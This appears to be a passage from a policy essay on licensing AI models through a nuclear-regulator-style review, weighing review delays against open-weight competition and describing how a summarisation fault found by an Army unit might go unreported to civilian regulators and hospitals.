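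Repairs could cause a longer delay, because changing the safeguards may alter the model's behavior in ways the earlier tests did not cover. If the regulator repeated all 30 days of testing, the review would take 105 days. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier in early December, so a free model of similar ability might be available before the hospitals had their licensed one. The delay would also hold back followers who need the public version for distillation, so the real loss of time would probably be smaller.

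Even a review that went perfectly would be slow for this industry. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 69 days after 5.1, so under this timetable the company would have applied for the second license before it received the first. The regulator would need the NRC's approach to minor changes, or its staff would spend most of their time on models about to be replaced.

The most serious failure would come after the license is granted. Suppose that on day 120 an Army unit notices that the model sometimes leaves warnings out of its summaries of very long reports. In a hospital, the same fault could leave a drug allergy out of the summary of a patient's record. The Army's logs are classified, and nothing in the 1974 pattern requires the Pentagon to tell the civilian regulator. The hospitals would keep using the model until their own staff noticed the problem or a patient was harmed.

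The Army could report the fault without revealing secrets. It could give the model version, the length of the documents and how often warnings disappeared, and leave out the operation. The regulator could then run the same test on the hospitals' version, which would also show whether the fault came from the shared model or from the Army's fine-tuning.
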